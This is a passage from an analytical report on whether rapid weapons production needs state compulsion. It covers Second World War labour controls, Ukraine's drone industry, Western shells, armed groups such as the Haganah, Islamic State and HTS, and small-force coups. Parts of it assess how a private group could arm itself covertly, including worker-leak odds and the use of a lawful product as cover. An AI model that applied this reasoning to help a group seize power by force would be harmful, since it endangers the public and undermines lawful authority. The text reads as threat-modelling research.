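Harrison (1988), in *Resource mobilization for World War II*, reprints estimates of each country's output of combat weapons at 1944 American prices:

| Country | Main control over workers | 1940 ($ billion) | 1942 ($ billion) | 1944 ($ billion) | Highest annual multiplier after 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Draft deferment, voluntary hiring rules | 1.5 | 20 | 42 | 4.4 (1942) |
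| Britain | Registration, direction, limits on quitting | 3.5 | 9 | 11 | 1.9 (1941) |
| Soviet Union | Prison for quitting | 5 | 11.5 | 16 | 1.7 (1941) |
| Germany | Forced foreign labour | 6 | 8.5 | 17 | 1.6 (1943) |

The United States used the least compulsion, yet it produced the most and grew fastest. Harrison calculates that in 1944 it devoted 54 percent of its national income to the war, including the supplies it gave to its allies, while Britain devoted 47 percent from its own resources.

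Governments compelled people to work because labour was short, and the shortage itself held back growth, so the other countries' slower growth does not show that compulsion slowed them down. The United States had idle workers and no enemy on its territory, and it started from a small base, which inflates its multiplier. Its output grew enough for household consumption to rise during the war, so people could move into war work without becoming poorer. The Soviet Union had full employment before the invasion and could offer its workers very little to buy.

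The American case is strong evidence that a very large surge does not need directed labour if there are enough workers and enough money to pay them. Compulsion mattered more elsewhere, partly because the state was also taking millions of men out of the factories to fight. By June 1943 the British armed forces had 4.3 million more people than in 1939. A private build-up that relied on machines instead of soldiers would not have to replace workers lost to military service.

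### Exemptions, wages and foreign recruits now

Russia and Ukraine both exempt arms workers from army service to staff their plants, much as American draft boards did. When Russia announced its partial mobilisation in September 2022, it let employees of defence companies defer their service. Putin said in early 2024 that the arms industry had added 520,000 jobs in about a year and a half. With unemployment a little over 2 percent in 2025, the plants had to compete for workers with civilian firms and the army, whose signing bonuses in some regions exceeded a year's average pay.

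Russia has also recruited abroad. The drone factory in the Alabuga economic zone attracted young women, mostly from Africa, with offers of paid work and training in fields such as hospitality. Several told reporters in 2024 that they had not learned until they arrived that they would be assembling attack drones. In August 2025 the South African government warned its citizens about such offers.

In Ukraine, a company with official "critical" status can reserve workers, which exempts them from call-up for a fixed period. Most such companies can reserve half of their eligible staff, and arms makers can reserve all of theirs. The employer generally must pay a reserved worker at least two and a half times the minimum wage, which came to 20,000 hryvnias a month in 2025 and about 21,600 from January 2026. In October 2025, parliament voted to let arms makers protect men from call-up for up to 45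 days while the men corrected problems with their military registration.

A worker reserved from conscription is free to quit, but if he does, he may be sent to the front. This gives a private drone maker a stronger hold over its staff than wages could. The hold exists only because the state conscripts workers who are not reserved, and the state can end it by revoking the status that lets the company reserve workers.

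### What wages can buy an outside group

For simple weapons, labour may be one of a group's smaller expenses. Suppose assembling a small drone from bought parts takes five hours. A million drones would then take five million hours, or a year's work for 2,500 people. Paying each worker $150,000, well above normal factory pay, would cost $375 million, less than a fifth of the $2 billion assumed earlier for the drones themselves. A group with that much money could outbid other employers for 2,500 people without noticeably disturbing the labour market.

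Skilled workers are harder to hire quickly. American employers could simplify jobs because they made long runs of the same product and had experienced people to plan the work. Workers can learn to assemble a settled drone design in weeks. Engineers who design motors, guidance software and explosives are much scarcer, and many would not leave good jobs for a vague offer from an unknown employer.

The greater problem is that any worker who quit could tell others what the plant made. At the American quit rate of September 1943, a plant with 2,500 workers would lose about 157 a month, or almost 1,900 a year. High pay would reduce quitting but not stop it. A private employer cannot get a court in Britain or the United States to order somebody back to work, and a confidentiality agreement cannot lawfully stop a worker from reporting a crime to the police.

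A small chance of exposure per worker adds up. If each worker had a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting the group in a given year, and they all decided independently, the chance that at least one would do so is:

- with 100 workers: 1 − 0.999^100 = about 10 percent
- with 2,500 workers: 1 − 0.999^2,500 = about 92 percent

The real risk could be lower, because most workers would see only one part of the process and the authorities might ignore a vague tip. It could also be higher, because one worker's suspicions can spread to others. Some of the women at Alabuga talked to reporters even though they had been misled about their jobs and were far from home.

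A lawful product offers better cover than secrecy does. People who believe they are making delivery drones have nothing to report, so the company can advertise for staff, train them and lose them without risking exposure. Once it switches to weapons, many workers will have to fit warheads or will notice others doing so, unless robots do the work by then. The company will have no legal means of stopping them from quitting or going to the police.

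## How fast production grew where command was weak

American munitions output rose steeply in 1941, when the government still had few compulsory controls over industry. In 1939 Roosevelt's War Resources Board had advised him to hand mobilisation to one all-powerful agency if the country went to war. He dissolved the board and shelved its report. A commission he set up in May 1940 could formally only advise. When he created the Office of Production Management, which started work in January 1941, he gave it two heads and insisted that the country needed no "Poobah, Czar, or Akoond of Swat", according to Landon-Lane and Rockoff. Officials could rank orders by priority, but the ban on civilian cars, the War Production Board and metal rationing came later.

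Even so, munitions output rose by at least half that year and may have tripled. Deliveries of military aircraft rose from about 6,000 to about 19,000. The American, British and French governments had offered money, and the ratings had helped a little.

The quantities were still small, and 1941 contributed only about a tenth of the growth in annual output between 1940 and 1944. Industry also had idle workers and machines to draw on, so it is impossible to tell from the growth of 1941 what money would have done without them. Sources disagree about how much slack remained by the end of the year. Judging by Gropman's unemployment figure, there was a good deal. Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, judges that the economy was already close to full employment and cites work that finds no excess capacity. Part of the disagreement is over whether to count people in government relief jobs as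 unemployed. If Ilzetzki is right, the even faster growth of 1942 needed something besides idle workers, which could have been command, money or higher productivity.

### Multipliers before and after a shock

Besides American fighters and American and Soviet tanks, the comparison that Denain and Rivière made for the research group Epoch AI covers rubber, drones and shells. The table adds the doubling times that their multipliers imply:

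| Case | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | After ÷ before | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighters, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 37 months | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 9 months | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 30 months | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | no growth | 5 months |
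| World FPV drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 80 months | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | no growth | 16 months |

The paper concludes that shocks speed up growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 "in the most comparable cases". It does not list those cases, but the range fits fighters, both kinds of tank, and shells. Including the other two products, rubber and drones, would widen the range to between 1.2 (drones) and 4.7 (rubber). There are reasons to leave out rubber, since the industry started from almost nothing and the government paid for all of it. The reasons to leave out drones are weaker, because they are the only product in the table that is also a kind of robot.

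Whether drones or American tanks sped up more also depends on how acceleration is measured. Tanks sped up more if one multiplier is divided by another, but drones did if doubling times are compared. The doubling time for drones fell by a factor of 2.7, from 80 months to 30, while for American tanks it fell by a factor of 1.6.

The choice of years matters even more. American factories made 331 tanks in 1940, 4,052 in 1941, 24,997 in 1942 and 29,497 in 1943. The average multiplier over those three steps is 4.47, the figure in the table:

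(29,497 ÷ 331)^(1/3) = 4.47

The yearly multipliers are 12.2, 6.2 and 1.2, so no single year was close to the average. Starting from 1941 instead of 1940 would lower the average to 2.7, barely above the 2.57 that Denain and Rivière give for the period before the shock, so the acceleration would almost disappear.

The four Second World War cases, which all involved strong state powers, have multipliers of 1.9 to 4.65 after the shock, while the two recent cases, with much weaker powers, have 1.3 and 1.7. Command could explain this difference, but so could money, since war took up a large part of national output in the 1940s and shells have taken a tiny part of Western budgets since 2022. Soviet tank output, under the harshest labour laws of any of these cases, grew only slightly faster than Western shell output, although the Soviet Union was moving its factories at the time.

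### Ukraine's drones

Ukraine's surge in drone production began outside the state. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, soldiers and volunteers bought civilian quadcopters and adapted them to drop grenades. Hobbyists who raced FPV drones, which the pilot steers through video goggles, worked out how to fit them with explosives and fly them into a target. Volunteers raised money online and assembled drones in flats, garages and small workshops, and some ran courses on building them at home.

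Little of this production needed a factory. An FPV drone is a carbon-fibre frame with four motors, a battery, a camera, a radio and a circuit board that controls the flight. Almost all of these parts came from China, where manufacturers already made them in large numbers for hobbyists and commercial users. Ukrainian workshops could therefore multiply their output without waiting for local motor plants.

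The government then made drone making easier and more profitable. In July 2022 it started the Army of Drones, a programme to raise money, buy drones and train pilots. In 2023 it simplified the approval of new models, exempted parts from import duties and tax, and let manufacturers earn up to 25 percent profit on state contracts. Officials counted seven drone makers at the time of the invasion and about 500 by 2025.

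State orders replaced donations as the main source of money. In December 2023 Zelensky promised a million drones for the following year. Struck-Feshchenko (2026) reports in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* that he later recalled the scepticism about this promise, and that he was now aiming for 20 million. In 2025 the state also began letting combat units choose their drones from an online marketplace, partly using points earned for confirmed hits, so makers had to compete for orders from the soldiers who used their products.

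Public figures for output are rough, and most come from officials with a reason to impress allies and Russia:

| Year | Drones made in Ukraine | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | A few thousand | |
| 2023 | 300,000 to 800,000 | Base too small to be useful |
| 2024 | About 2.2 million | 2.8 to 7.3 |
| 2025 | About 4 million | 1.8 |
| 2026 | About 10 million expected | 2.5 |

Two later reports support a steep rise in 2026. РБК-Україна's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*, from November, puts the year's output of FPV drones alone at 8 to 9 million. According to Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, the ministry said in October that deliveries to its procurement agency were almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025, and that the number of drones under contract was 5.5 times as high. The headline overstates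 the increase, since 3.7 times as many is a rise of 270 percent. Deliveries to one agency can also grow faster than national output if the agency takes over purchases that other buyers used to make.

From 2024 to 2026 the average multiplier is about 2.1, so output doubled about every 11 months. American munitions output grew faster than that in 1942 but more slowly in 1943. Denain and Rivière's multiplier for FPV drones is much lower, at 1.32, because it covers the whole world, including countries where the war made little difference to demand.

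The Ukrainian state had command powers in these years. It exempted arms workers from conscription, and for most of the war it stopped companies from selling drones abroad. But it did not ration motors among workshops or order car factories to make drones. Its main contribution was money, and a lack of money also seems to have been the main limit on production. Ukrainian manufacturers complained for years that they could make far more than the state could afford to buy. In June 2026 Zelensky said that output could be doubled (Костенко, 2026, *Цьогоріч Україна виготовить близько 10 млн дронів, але можемо подвоїти цю кількість*).

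This drone production is the best evidence so far that people can make a militarily important weapon at wartime rates with little compulsion over materials or plants. But drones are cheap. If the average drone costs $500, ten million cost $5 billion, while American munitions output in 1944 was worth more than $1 trillion in today's money.

Ukraine's workshops also had help that a private build-up would lack. The public wanted them to succeed, soldiers reported what failed, and the authorities welcomed new arms makers instead of investigating them. The workshops' weak point was the supply of parts. When China began restricting exports of some drones and components in September 2023, they had to find other routes or make the parts themselves.

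### Shells and interceptor missiles

Western governments had far more money than Ukraine, but their output of artillery shells grew more slowly. The United States made about 14,000 155-millimetre shells a month before the invasion and about 40,000 a month in 2025, so output multiplied by about 1.4 a year on average. The army had aimed for 100,000 a month by October 2025.

In March 2023 European Union governments promised Ukraine a million shells within a year, but they delivered about half by the deadline. In May 2023 the European Commission proposed a law to expand ammunition production. It would have let the Commission require companies to fill certain orders first, much like an American priority rating. Member governments objected, and the law that passed in July kept the proposed subsidies but not this power.

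Compulsion could have helped by moving explosives and steel from other customers to shell makers and by settling which countries' orders came first. The bigger problems were that the plants were small and several materials were scarce. The last American factory making TNT had closed in 1986, and the army ordered a new one only in November 2024, so there was no American-made TNT for a priority rating to redirect. The United States had rating powers throughout and used them for most of its weapons contracts, yet its shell output grew no faster than Europe's.

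Manufacturers also gave the same reason for hesitating as their predecessors had in 1940. They wanted contracts lasting several years before they paid for new production lines, and governments were slow to sign them. So the shell case shows what happens when buyers have money but do not commit it early. It is weaker evidence of what full guarantees would have achieved without compulsion.

Production of interceptor missiles grew even more slowly. Lockheed Martin delivered about 500 of its newest Patriot interceptors in 2024 and 620 in 2025, a multiplier of 1.24. The target in the January 2026 framework agreement is 2,000 a year. If the company reaches that rate in seven years, the average multiplier will be 1.18 and the doubling time about four years. Each missile needs a radar seeker and a rocket motor from specialised suppliers, which also have to expand. Missile seekers are not sold to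 hobbyists, unlike drone motors, which a workshop can buy from dozens of sellers.

### A commercial ramp

Some private companies have grown at wartime rates in peacetime. SpaceX launched the first 60 satellites of its Starlink internet network in May 2019 and about 120 in total that year, followed by more than 800 in 2020, just under 1,000 in 2021 and about 1,700 in 2022. The average annual multiplier from 2019 to 2022 was 2.4, close to the 2.8 for American fighters. Growth followed the familiar pattern, with a sevenfold jump from a tiny base and much slower growth after that. From 2023 the count levelled off at around 2,000 a year for a time, but the new satellites were about three times as heavy, so the amount of hardware kept growing.

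SpaceX could not force anyone to sell to it, but it avoided much of that problem by making most of the satellite itself, and it owned the rockets. Investors funded the network because they expected subscribers to pay for it, and government launch contracts had already helped build up the company. American regulators also licensed the satellites and their radio frequencies, and the rockets launched from government ranges.

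A private firm can increase its output of a complex machine roughly as fast as wartime industry did, if it has a few years, a great deal of money and a product the state allows. But a couple of thousand satellites a year is a small output by wartime standards, and the company was not competing with a national mobilisation for materials.

### What full factories did with more orders

Ilzetzki finds that the number of aircraft produced in America grew 3.5-fold between January 1942 and the wartime peak, while the hours and floor space used to make them each grew about 2.5-fold. Productivity, meaning output per unit of labour and capital together, therefore rose by about 40 percent. When output is measured by weight, which allows for the shift to bigger aircraft, productivity rose by roughly 250 percent.

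It is hard to tell whether the orders caused this, because officials tended to give contracts to plants they expected to deliver quickly. A plant might have had more orders because it was already productive. Ilzetzki shows that this happened. The production lines that accumulated the most output were already more productive a year earlier.

To get around this, Ilzetzki uses changes in military strategy. In August 1943, for example, the air force lost 60 of the 376 bombers it sent against targets in Germany beyond the range of their fighter escorts. Such losses strengthened the case for long-range fighters, and orders for fighters rose across the industry for reasons unrelated to any one plant's efficiency. Ilzetzki therefore predicts demand at each production line from the output of the same broad type of aircraft at all the other plants, and checks how the line's productivity changed.

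A 1 percent rise in demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent within a year. If that held for large increases, a plant whose orders doubled would become about 26 percent more productive, and could fill them with 59 percent more labour and capital instead of 100 percent more. The effect was 60 to 100 percent larger in plants that were using their machines and workers most intensively when the war began. Those plants were more likely to replace custom work with production lines, and they moved about 10 percent of their hours to subcontractors within six months of a rise in demand. They also did better at keeping workers from quitting or missing work.

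This counts against the idea that only a state can push an industry past its capacity, since managers of factories already at capacity found ways to make more when buyers wanted more. But the method compares plants in the same month, so it cannot detect the effect of anything that helped all of them at once, such as priority ratings, public finance for new plants and the draft. Aircraft makers also worked mostly under cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts, which made it less risky to try new methods.

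### Learning, machines and time

Another reason for cheaper production is practice. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of an aircraft fell by a steady proportion each time a plant's total output doubled:

cost of the nth unit = cost of the first × n^(−b)

If each doubling of cumulative output cuts the unit cost by 20 percent, b is about 0.32, and the thousandth aircraft costs about 11 percent as much as the first. A producer gets this benefit only by producing, so one that makes ten times as many drones should also learn to make them more cheaply.

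The classic example became the Liberty ship, a standard cargo ship. American yards built about 2,700 of them, and the labour needed to build each one fell by more than half during the war. In 1965 Leonard Rapping attributed the gain to learning. But in 2001 Peter Thompson collected better data on the yards' equipment and found that most of the improvement came from more capital per worker. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) reviews this dispute, along with earlier work that found costs fell at very different rates from one yard to another, even for the same type of ship. This suggests that management was also a cause. If Thompson is right, public money produced part of the gain credited to experience, because the government had paid for most of the yards and their cranes.

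Lafond and colleagues then try to separate the effect of experience from that of time. In peacetime the two usually grow together, so their effects are almost impossible to tell apart. During the war, production rose steeply and then fell, so experience no longer grew in line with time. In their example, monthly output of Ford's M-20 armoured car reached 400 in September 1943, four months after production began, and dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours needed to build each car kept falling.

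Lafond and colleagues apply the same idea to 152 monthly series on labour productivity and to changes in the cost of more than 500 military products. Experience and time each account for about half of the average fall in cost, with wide differences between products. They do not claim to know what caused either half. The half linked to experience could come from practice, research or better machines. The half linked to time could come from general advances in technology, which would reach any manufacturer, or from wartime state measures that helped all manufacturers, such as making firms share their methods.

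An outside group could get the half of the gains that came from experience if it could produce in quantity. But its first units would be expensive unless it had already made many similar civilian products or could hire people who had.

### Germany's "armaments miracle"

Germany's record is a test of whether tighter direction raises output, because arms production seemed to rise sharply after Albert Speer became armaments minister in February 1942. His ministry's index of arms output more than tripled by July 1944, while employment in the industry grew by only about 30 percent, so output per worker would have risen about 2.3-fold. Historians long credited the increase to Speer's reforms, which cut the number of weapon types, limited design changes, made companies share know-how and replaced cost-plus contracts with fixed prices.

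Budraß, Scherner and Streb (2005), in *Demystifying the German “armament miracle” during World War II*, point out that Speer's officials used two poor months at the start of 1942 as the base of the index. The officials also counted weapons made in occupied countries and old aircraft that had only been repaired. In occupied Poland, output for the German forces nearly quadrupled between February 1942 and May 1944, which raised the index without any German factory doing better.

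They then used state auditors' reports on seven companies, together representing about half of Germany's aircraft makers. Output per worker at these companies grew by 17.3 percent a year in 1938 and 1939, 9.2 percent in 1940 and 6 percent in 1941. Under Speer, it grew by 3.5 percent in 1942 and 3.7 percent in 1943. Compounded growth was 59 percent over the four years before he could have had any effect and 7 percent over the next two.

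Most of the early gain seems to have come from learning. The average time three of the companies took to build a Ju 88 bomber fell from 100,000 hours in October 1939 to 15,317 in August 1941. Output per worker fell at Heinkel, which had to switch from building whole bombers to building wings, and then to a different bomber. Aircraft companies had also worked under fixed-price contracts since 1937, and those building the Ju 88 were already sharing their methods before Speer made companies do so. The rest of the growth came from more machines and more workers, many of them forced.

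The finding may extend beyond aircraft. *The Mirage of the German Armament Miracle in World War II* (Scherner and Streb, 2016) revises the figures for the whole arms industry and finds no break in 1942. Output and productivity had dipped in 1941, probably because companies were reorganising their suppliers and installing equipment, and the dip made the recovery look like a miracle.

This evidence does not show that Germany could have armed itself without command. The Ju 88 programme was a state project, in which the government gave the aircraft maker Junkers authority over the flow of materials and labour to other companies. The audits are evidence against the view that a new minister and new rules caused the growth, but they include no German aircraft industry without state direction for comparison.

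They also mostly stop before the 1944 surge in aircraft production, which is better evidence for command. That year a special staff received priority over every other arms programme and the power to take almost any measure to make more fighters. Germany built 1,323 aircraft in February and 3,538 in September. Part of the rise was a recovery from heavy air raids on aircraft factories in late February, and part came from building small fighters in place of bombers. But total airframe weight doubled by July, which suggests that absolute priority can move people and materials into one product within a few months, even in a country already short of both.

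## Armed groups that made weapons before holding a state

Some armed groups have made weapons in quantity while a government was trying to stop them. Several governed territory at the time, so they could tax residents, seize buildings and conscript people much as a state does. If large-scale production depends on such powers, these groups should have made far more weapons than groups that governed no territory.

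### Producing under someone else's rule

The Haganah was the main Jewish militia in Palestine, which Britain ruled until May 1948. Its workshops had made 450 Sten submachine guns but hardly any ammunition, and the British could imprison or even execute Jews caught with weapons, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Unexpected Israel*. The Haganah therefore set up a secret ammunition plant. Working in two shifts, 45 people made 2.25 million bullets there from 1946 to 1948, and output peaked at 40,000 a day, according to The Jewish Press.

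Production grew quickly once war with the Arabs of Palestine began in late 1947. David Ben-Gurion, who headed the Jewish leadership and became Israel's first prime minister, wrote down the results in his diary. In an entry for 11 December in the Ben-Gurion Archive (1947), an engineer reported that 2,000 Stens would be ready that week and that the next 5,000 would take a year. By 29 March the plan was much more ambitious, according to a later entry in the Ben-Gurion Archive (1948):

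| | October 1947 to March 1948 (delivered) | March to August 1948 (planned) | Planned ÷ delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sten guns | 3,400 | 12,000 | 3.5 |
| 9 mm rounds | Over 1.5 million | 3 million | About 2 |
| 3-inch mortar rounds | 4,000 | 30,000 | 7.5 |
| Hand grenades | 55,000 | 14,000 | 0.3 |
| Workers | About 500 | 600 to 700 | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| Cost (Palestine pounds) | 70,000 to 80,000 | 350,000 to 450,000 | About 5 |

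The Haganah planned to increase Sten production over six months by almost as large a factor as American munitions output grew over the whole of 1942. But it started from fewer than 600 guns a month, and its plan ran well past 14 May, when Israel declared independence and acquired a state's powers. Some of the targets also depended on materials that had not arrived. The Haganah was importing explosives and propellant from America and Italy.

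About 200 of the 500 workers were at subcontractors. A separate programme, which began in January and made mostly mines, was to use 85 factories. Its head wanted 100,000 pounds for materials in April alone, more than the gun and ammunition workshops had spent in six months. A lack of money and imported materials seems to have limited output more than a lack of workers did.

The Jewish leadership had some authority of its own. It raised money from a community of more than 600,000 people and had begun calling up young men, though British law gave it no power to do so. In March Ben-Gurion noted proposals to confiscate steel and copper and to conscript men aged 25 to 35 into labour brigades. These were still proposals, so the workshops had probably grown without such measures.

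Home production was also small compared with what the Haganah could buy. In early April 1948 a single ship from Czechoslovakia brought about 4,500 rifles, 200 machine guns and five million rounds, more than twice as many rounds as the secret plant ever made. According to Vining, the Haganah's workshops made 4,000 or more Stens, and it also captured and smuggled others.

Myanmar's army has been fighting groups with and without their own arms factories. When it seized power in 2021, hundreds of new resistance groups formed alongside ethnic armies that had held border areas for decades. Many of the ethnic armies run weapons factories and buy arms, according to *The war from the sky* (2025), a study by ACLED, which records political violence. The new groups, which had less money and fewer connections, made improvised weapons and relied on the ethnic armies for better ones. Recruits from central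 Myanmar who went to the border areas came home with rifles from factories run by the Kachin and Wa armies, according to Frontier Myanmar.

The National Unity Government, which opponents of the coup set up to rival the junta, is trying to arm more than 300 battalions. In BNI's interview *The Ministry of Defence under the National Unity Government*, an official put the government's defence budget at about $100 million and said 60 percent of this went on buying and making arms. Basic weapons for one battalion cost over $1 million. Arming 300 battalions would therefore cost at least $300 million, and the $60 million for arms would cover no more than a fifth of that. The official's own estimate was between a fifth and a sixth. The defence minister was more optimistic, telling the shadow parliament that the ministry could meet requests for factory-made weapons, according to the Burmese news outlet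 DVB.

Nobody has published a total for the resistance's drone production, but ACLED counted over 2,100 drone strike events by resistance groups between December 2021 and mid-2025. The count leaves out strikes during battles and counts several strikes on one place in one day as one event, so it understates how often the groups used drones.

Their drone use then declined. The junta asked China to stop exporting drone parts to the resistance, China closed some border crossings, and the price of an agricultural drone rose from about $3,000 in 2023 to about $6,250. The junta's army also jammed the drones' radio links. One small group went back to fighting on the ground after losing seven drones, while the Kachin army, which had more money and better equipment, could overcome the jamming.

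### Producing on territory they governed

Islamic State captured Mosul in June 2014 and came to rule millions of people in Iraq and Syria. When Iraqi forces fought their way into the east of the city in late 2016, investigators from Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons, went with them and examined six production sites. Dettmer (2016) reports in *Monitoring Group* that in six days the investigators found more than 5,000 rockets and mortar rounds at various stages of production. The investigators inferred that Islamic State had made tens of thousands in the months before the battle.

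That is a rough extrapolation, and without figures for earlier months it is impossible to calculate a multiplier. But the amount is large for a group without a recognised state. The United States was making about 14,000 artillery shells a month before Russia invaded Ukraine, though an artillery shell is harder to make than a mortar round.

The Cipher Brief's *ISIS Is Producing Weapons Like an Industrial State* reports that a central office issued specifications and that the workshops sent it regular figures on output and quality, so mortar rounds from one town fitted mortars from another. The organisation's director told von Hein, in *'IS' weapons production unprecedented*, that this was "way beyond what we have seen before" from an insurgent force. The investigators did not publish the number of workers.

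Islamic State taxed residents and sold oil, so it could pay for its weapons production without outside donors. It still bought most of its chemicals on the Turkish market, where it had no authority and had to pay like any other customer. Coalition and Iraqi aircraft bombed its plants, and it lost the rest of Mosul in July 2017.

Hamas, which took control of Gaza in 2007, built up its stock of weapons over many years. It smuggled in many of its longer-range rockets, then turned to local production as Egypt closed the tunnels under the border, according to *Gaza's Rockets*. Some of the local models used Iranian technology. After the 2014 war with Israel, Hamas restored its stock to the pre-war number, but mostly with lower-quality short-range rockets, according to Daoud in *Hamas Rocket Arsenal Restored to Pre-Protective Edge Numbers*.

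Israeli officials estimated that Hamas had about 20,000 rockets in October 2023 (Shoval 2024, *Is Hamas running out of rockets*). Before the 2014 war, common Israeli estimates for all the groups in Gaza were around 10,000. If both figures are about right, the stock grew by roughly 8 percent a year over nine years. The two estimates are not quite comparable because the later one includes mortar shells. Production was higher than the growth in the stock, since the groups fired thousands of rockets in between.

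This slow accumulation let Hamas fire about 3,000 rockets in the first four hours of its attack on 7 October, according to JNS's *Israel officials estimate Hamas running out of rockets*. By late January it may have had only a few hundred left. If nobody stops it, a group can stockpile weapons for years instead of producing them quickly, but once fighting starts it cannot replace its losses as fast as they occur.

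### The drones that helped take Damascus

Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) is the only group here that made weapons on its own territory and then overthrew the government it was fighting. It became the dominant force in Idlib, north-western Syria, in 2017 and ran the province through a civilian administration, according to EUAA's *Territorial control and main armed actors*. After heavy losses to the Syrian army in early 2020, HTS and its allies spent more than four years preparing a new offensive.

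HTS commanders told Trew (*Falcon drones, rockets and night-vision snipers*) that they had founded a military academy and made mortars, ammunition, rockets and armoured vehicles. *The Drones of Hayat Tahrir al-Sham* (McDonald, 2024) dates the group's drone production to 2019. A specialised brigade built the drones in small workshops. *Hayat Tahrir al-Sham’s Drone Force* (Dass, 2024) says the brigade had a substantial budget and that its head reportedly answered directly to the leader of HTS.

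Many of the parts were ordinary commercial goods from China and elsewhere, which HTS bought through intermediaries. Ukraine's volunteers could import similar parts with their government's approval, but HTS had to smuggle them in. In Al Majalla's interview *Syrian military leader*, Ahmed al-Dalati, a commander in an allied group, said the rebels lost nearly half of their materials in transit. At that rate, they had to buy almost twice as much as they needed. Russian aircraft also destroyed a drone factory in Idlib in May 2023.

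HTS has not published production figures, but its rate of use gives a rough idea of the quantities. One analyst whom Dass cites put the brigade's drone strikes at up to 20 a day during the offensive, which lasted 12 days. That makes at most 240 strikes:

20 strikes a day × 12 days = 240 strikes

HTS would have needed more drones than that if some missed or if some strikes used several, and it also flew drones for reconnaissance. But it probably used hundreds of attack drones rather than tens of thousands. At its 2026 rate, Ukraine makes 240 drones in about 13 minutes.

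Ignatius reports in *Syrian rebels had help from Ukraine in humiliating Russia* that Ukrainian intelligence sent about 150 drones and 20 experienced operators to Idlib a few weeks before the offensive. His Western sources thought the aid played only a modest role, and al-Dalati denied that there was any. But if the drones were delivered, they may have mattered more than those sources thought, because 150 drones would have been a large addition to a force making 20 strikes a day.

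McDonald attributes the victory mainly to the rebels' training and the weakness of the government and its allies. Russia was busy in Ukraine, Hezbollah had just fought a war with Israel, and much of the Syrian army stopped fighting after Aleppo fell. The drones helped, partly because the army had little defence against them, but a few hundred drones would probably not have brought down an army determined to fight.

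### What governing territory added

These cases weaken the strongest version of the claim. When Islamic State, Hamas and HTS built their arms industries, they did not control the states they were fighting, and no major power recognised any of them as a government. Islamic State still made tens of thousands of munitions. Control of a city or a province was enough to support a small weapons industry.

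These armed groups give more support to the moderate view that state powers help but are not essential. Islamic State and Hamas could draw on local taxes, while Myanmar's newer groups had to ask larger ones for rifles. The Haganah partly fits this pattern. It produced more than a typical underground movement, and the community organisation behind it already worked somewhat like a government.

However, these groups' local powers were only some of those that governments used in the 1940s. Taxation gave them a form of guaranteed finance, and they could take over workshops and buildings. But they could not compel foreign suppliers to sell them chemicals, engines or electronics, and dependence on these imports often limited what they could make. There is also little evidence that their weapons production depended on directing workers into factories.

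The main benefit of territory may have been protection from the police. Dass credits territory with giving HTS import routes for parts and expertise, and a safe place to develop its drones. Unlike the Haganah's workers, workers in Idlib could go to an arms workshop every day without risking arrest by the government they were fighting. Such protection is different from command power, and a company could get something similar for as long as its products were legal. Holding territory did not protect these armed groups from airstrikes or blockades.

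Groups that hold territory also tend to be larger and richer than groups that do not, which weakens the comparison. More weapons also help a group capture territory, so weapons production may partly explain territorial control, rather than the reverse. It is hard to tell how much the right to tax or requisition contributed by itself.

These groups were also large. HTS and its allies had about 43,000 fighters, according to EUAA's *Hay’at Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) and allied groups*, and al-Dalati put the population of Idlib at 5.5 million. A company executive with a few dozen trusted colleagues would have no comparable population to tax or recruit from, and would need machines or hired workers instead.

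### Captured, bought and donated weapons

A group can take power without fast production if it can get weapons that others have already made. Islamic State used its own munitions to supplement captured ones. It took large quantities from the Iraqi and Syrian armies, and later acquired arms that foreign governments had bought for Syrian rebels. Conflict Armament Research's *Analysis of weapons and ammunition captured from Islamic State forces* identified anti-tank rockets of the same type Saudi Arabia had supplied to rebels in 2013.

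HTS could also easily get basic weapons because Turkey and Arab states had sent so many to Syria since 2011, according to the Financial Times' *How Syria’s rebels became makers of drones and guided missiles*. Its own factories mattered most for drones and missiles. During the 2024 offensive, the rebels captured more equipment that the army abandoned, according to Middle East Eye. The Taliban retook Afghanistan in 2021 without anything like a wartime arms industry, and took much of the Afghan army's American equipment as that army collapsed.

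These groups could do without a production surge partly because states had already paid for the weapons. An outside group without soldiers would find it harder to get weapons this way, because someone has to defeat or persuade the first garrison to get its weapons, and foreign governments usually give arms to groups that are already fighting. The Haganah could buy from Czechoslovakia because its government was willing to sell. If a private group bought several thousand rifles, it would alert the authorities much sooner than if it bought electric motors.

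### Coups with very few soldiers

Soldiers who already have weapons don't need factories, and some coups began with very few soldiers. The three examples mentioned earlier (150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey and 10 in Ghana) come from a 2020 book by the political scientist Erica De Bruin, which Davidson and colleagues cite. The Gabon example is wrong in important respects, and the Ghana figure is easy to misread.

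Davidson and colleagues date the Gabon coup to 1963 and call it successful, while Marshall's *Conflict Trends in Africa* dates it to 18 February 1964 and lists it as a failed attempt. The 150 soldiers captured President Léon M'ba and removed him from office, but a stronger French force restored him within about two days. Ruth First, who studied coups in Africa, cited Gabon as a case where outside intervention reinstated a government that had already fallen.

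The figure for Dahomey, now Benin, is correct. Sixty paratroopers removed President Christophe Soglo in December 1967. Soglo was a general who had himself taken power in a coup, so the army was already used to deciding who governed.

Ten soldiers may have started the coup in Ghana on 31 December 1981, but most of the force that brought down the government joined them later. Their leader, Jerry Rawlings, had ruled the country for a few months in 1979. His men drove around the main barracks in Accra calling for support and at first got little response. Over several hours word spread that Rawlings was behind them, and the troops there joined in. Soldiers then took the airport, the army headquarters and the radio station. Brittain's *Ghana's Precarious Revolution* reports that urban workers also supported the coup immediately.

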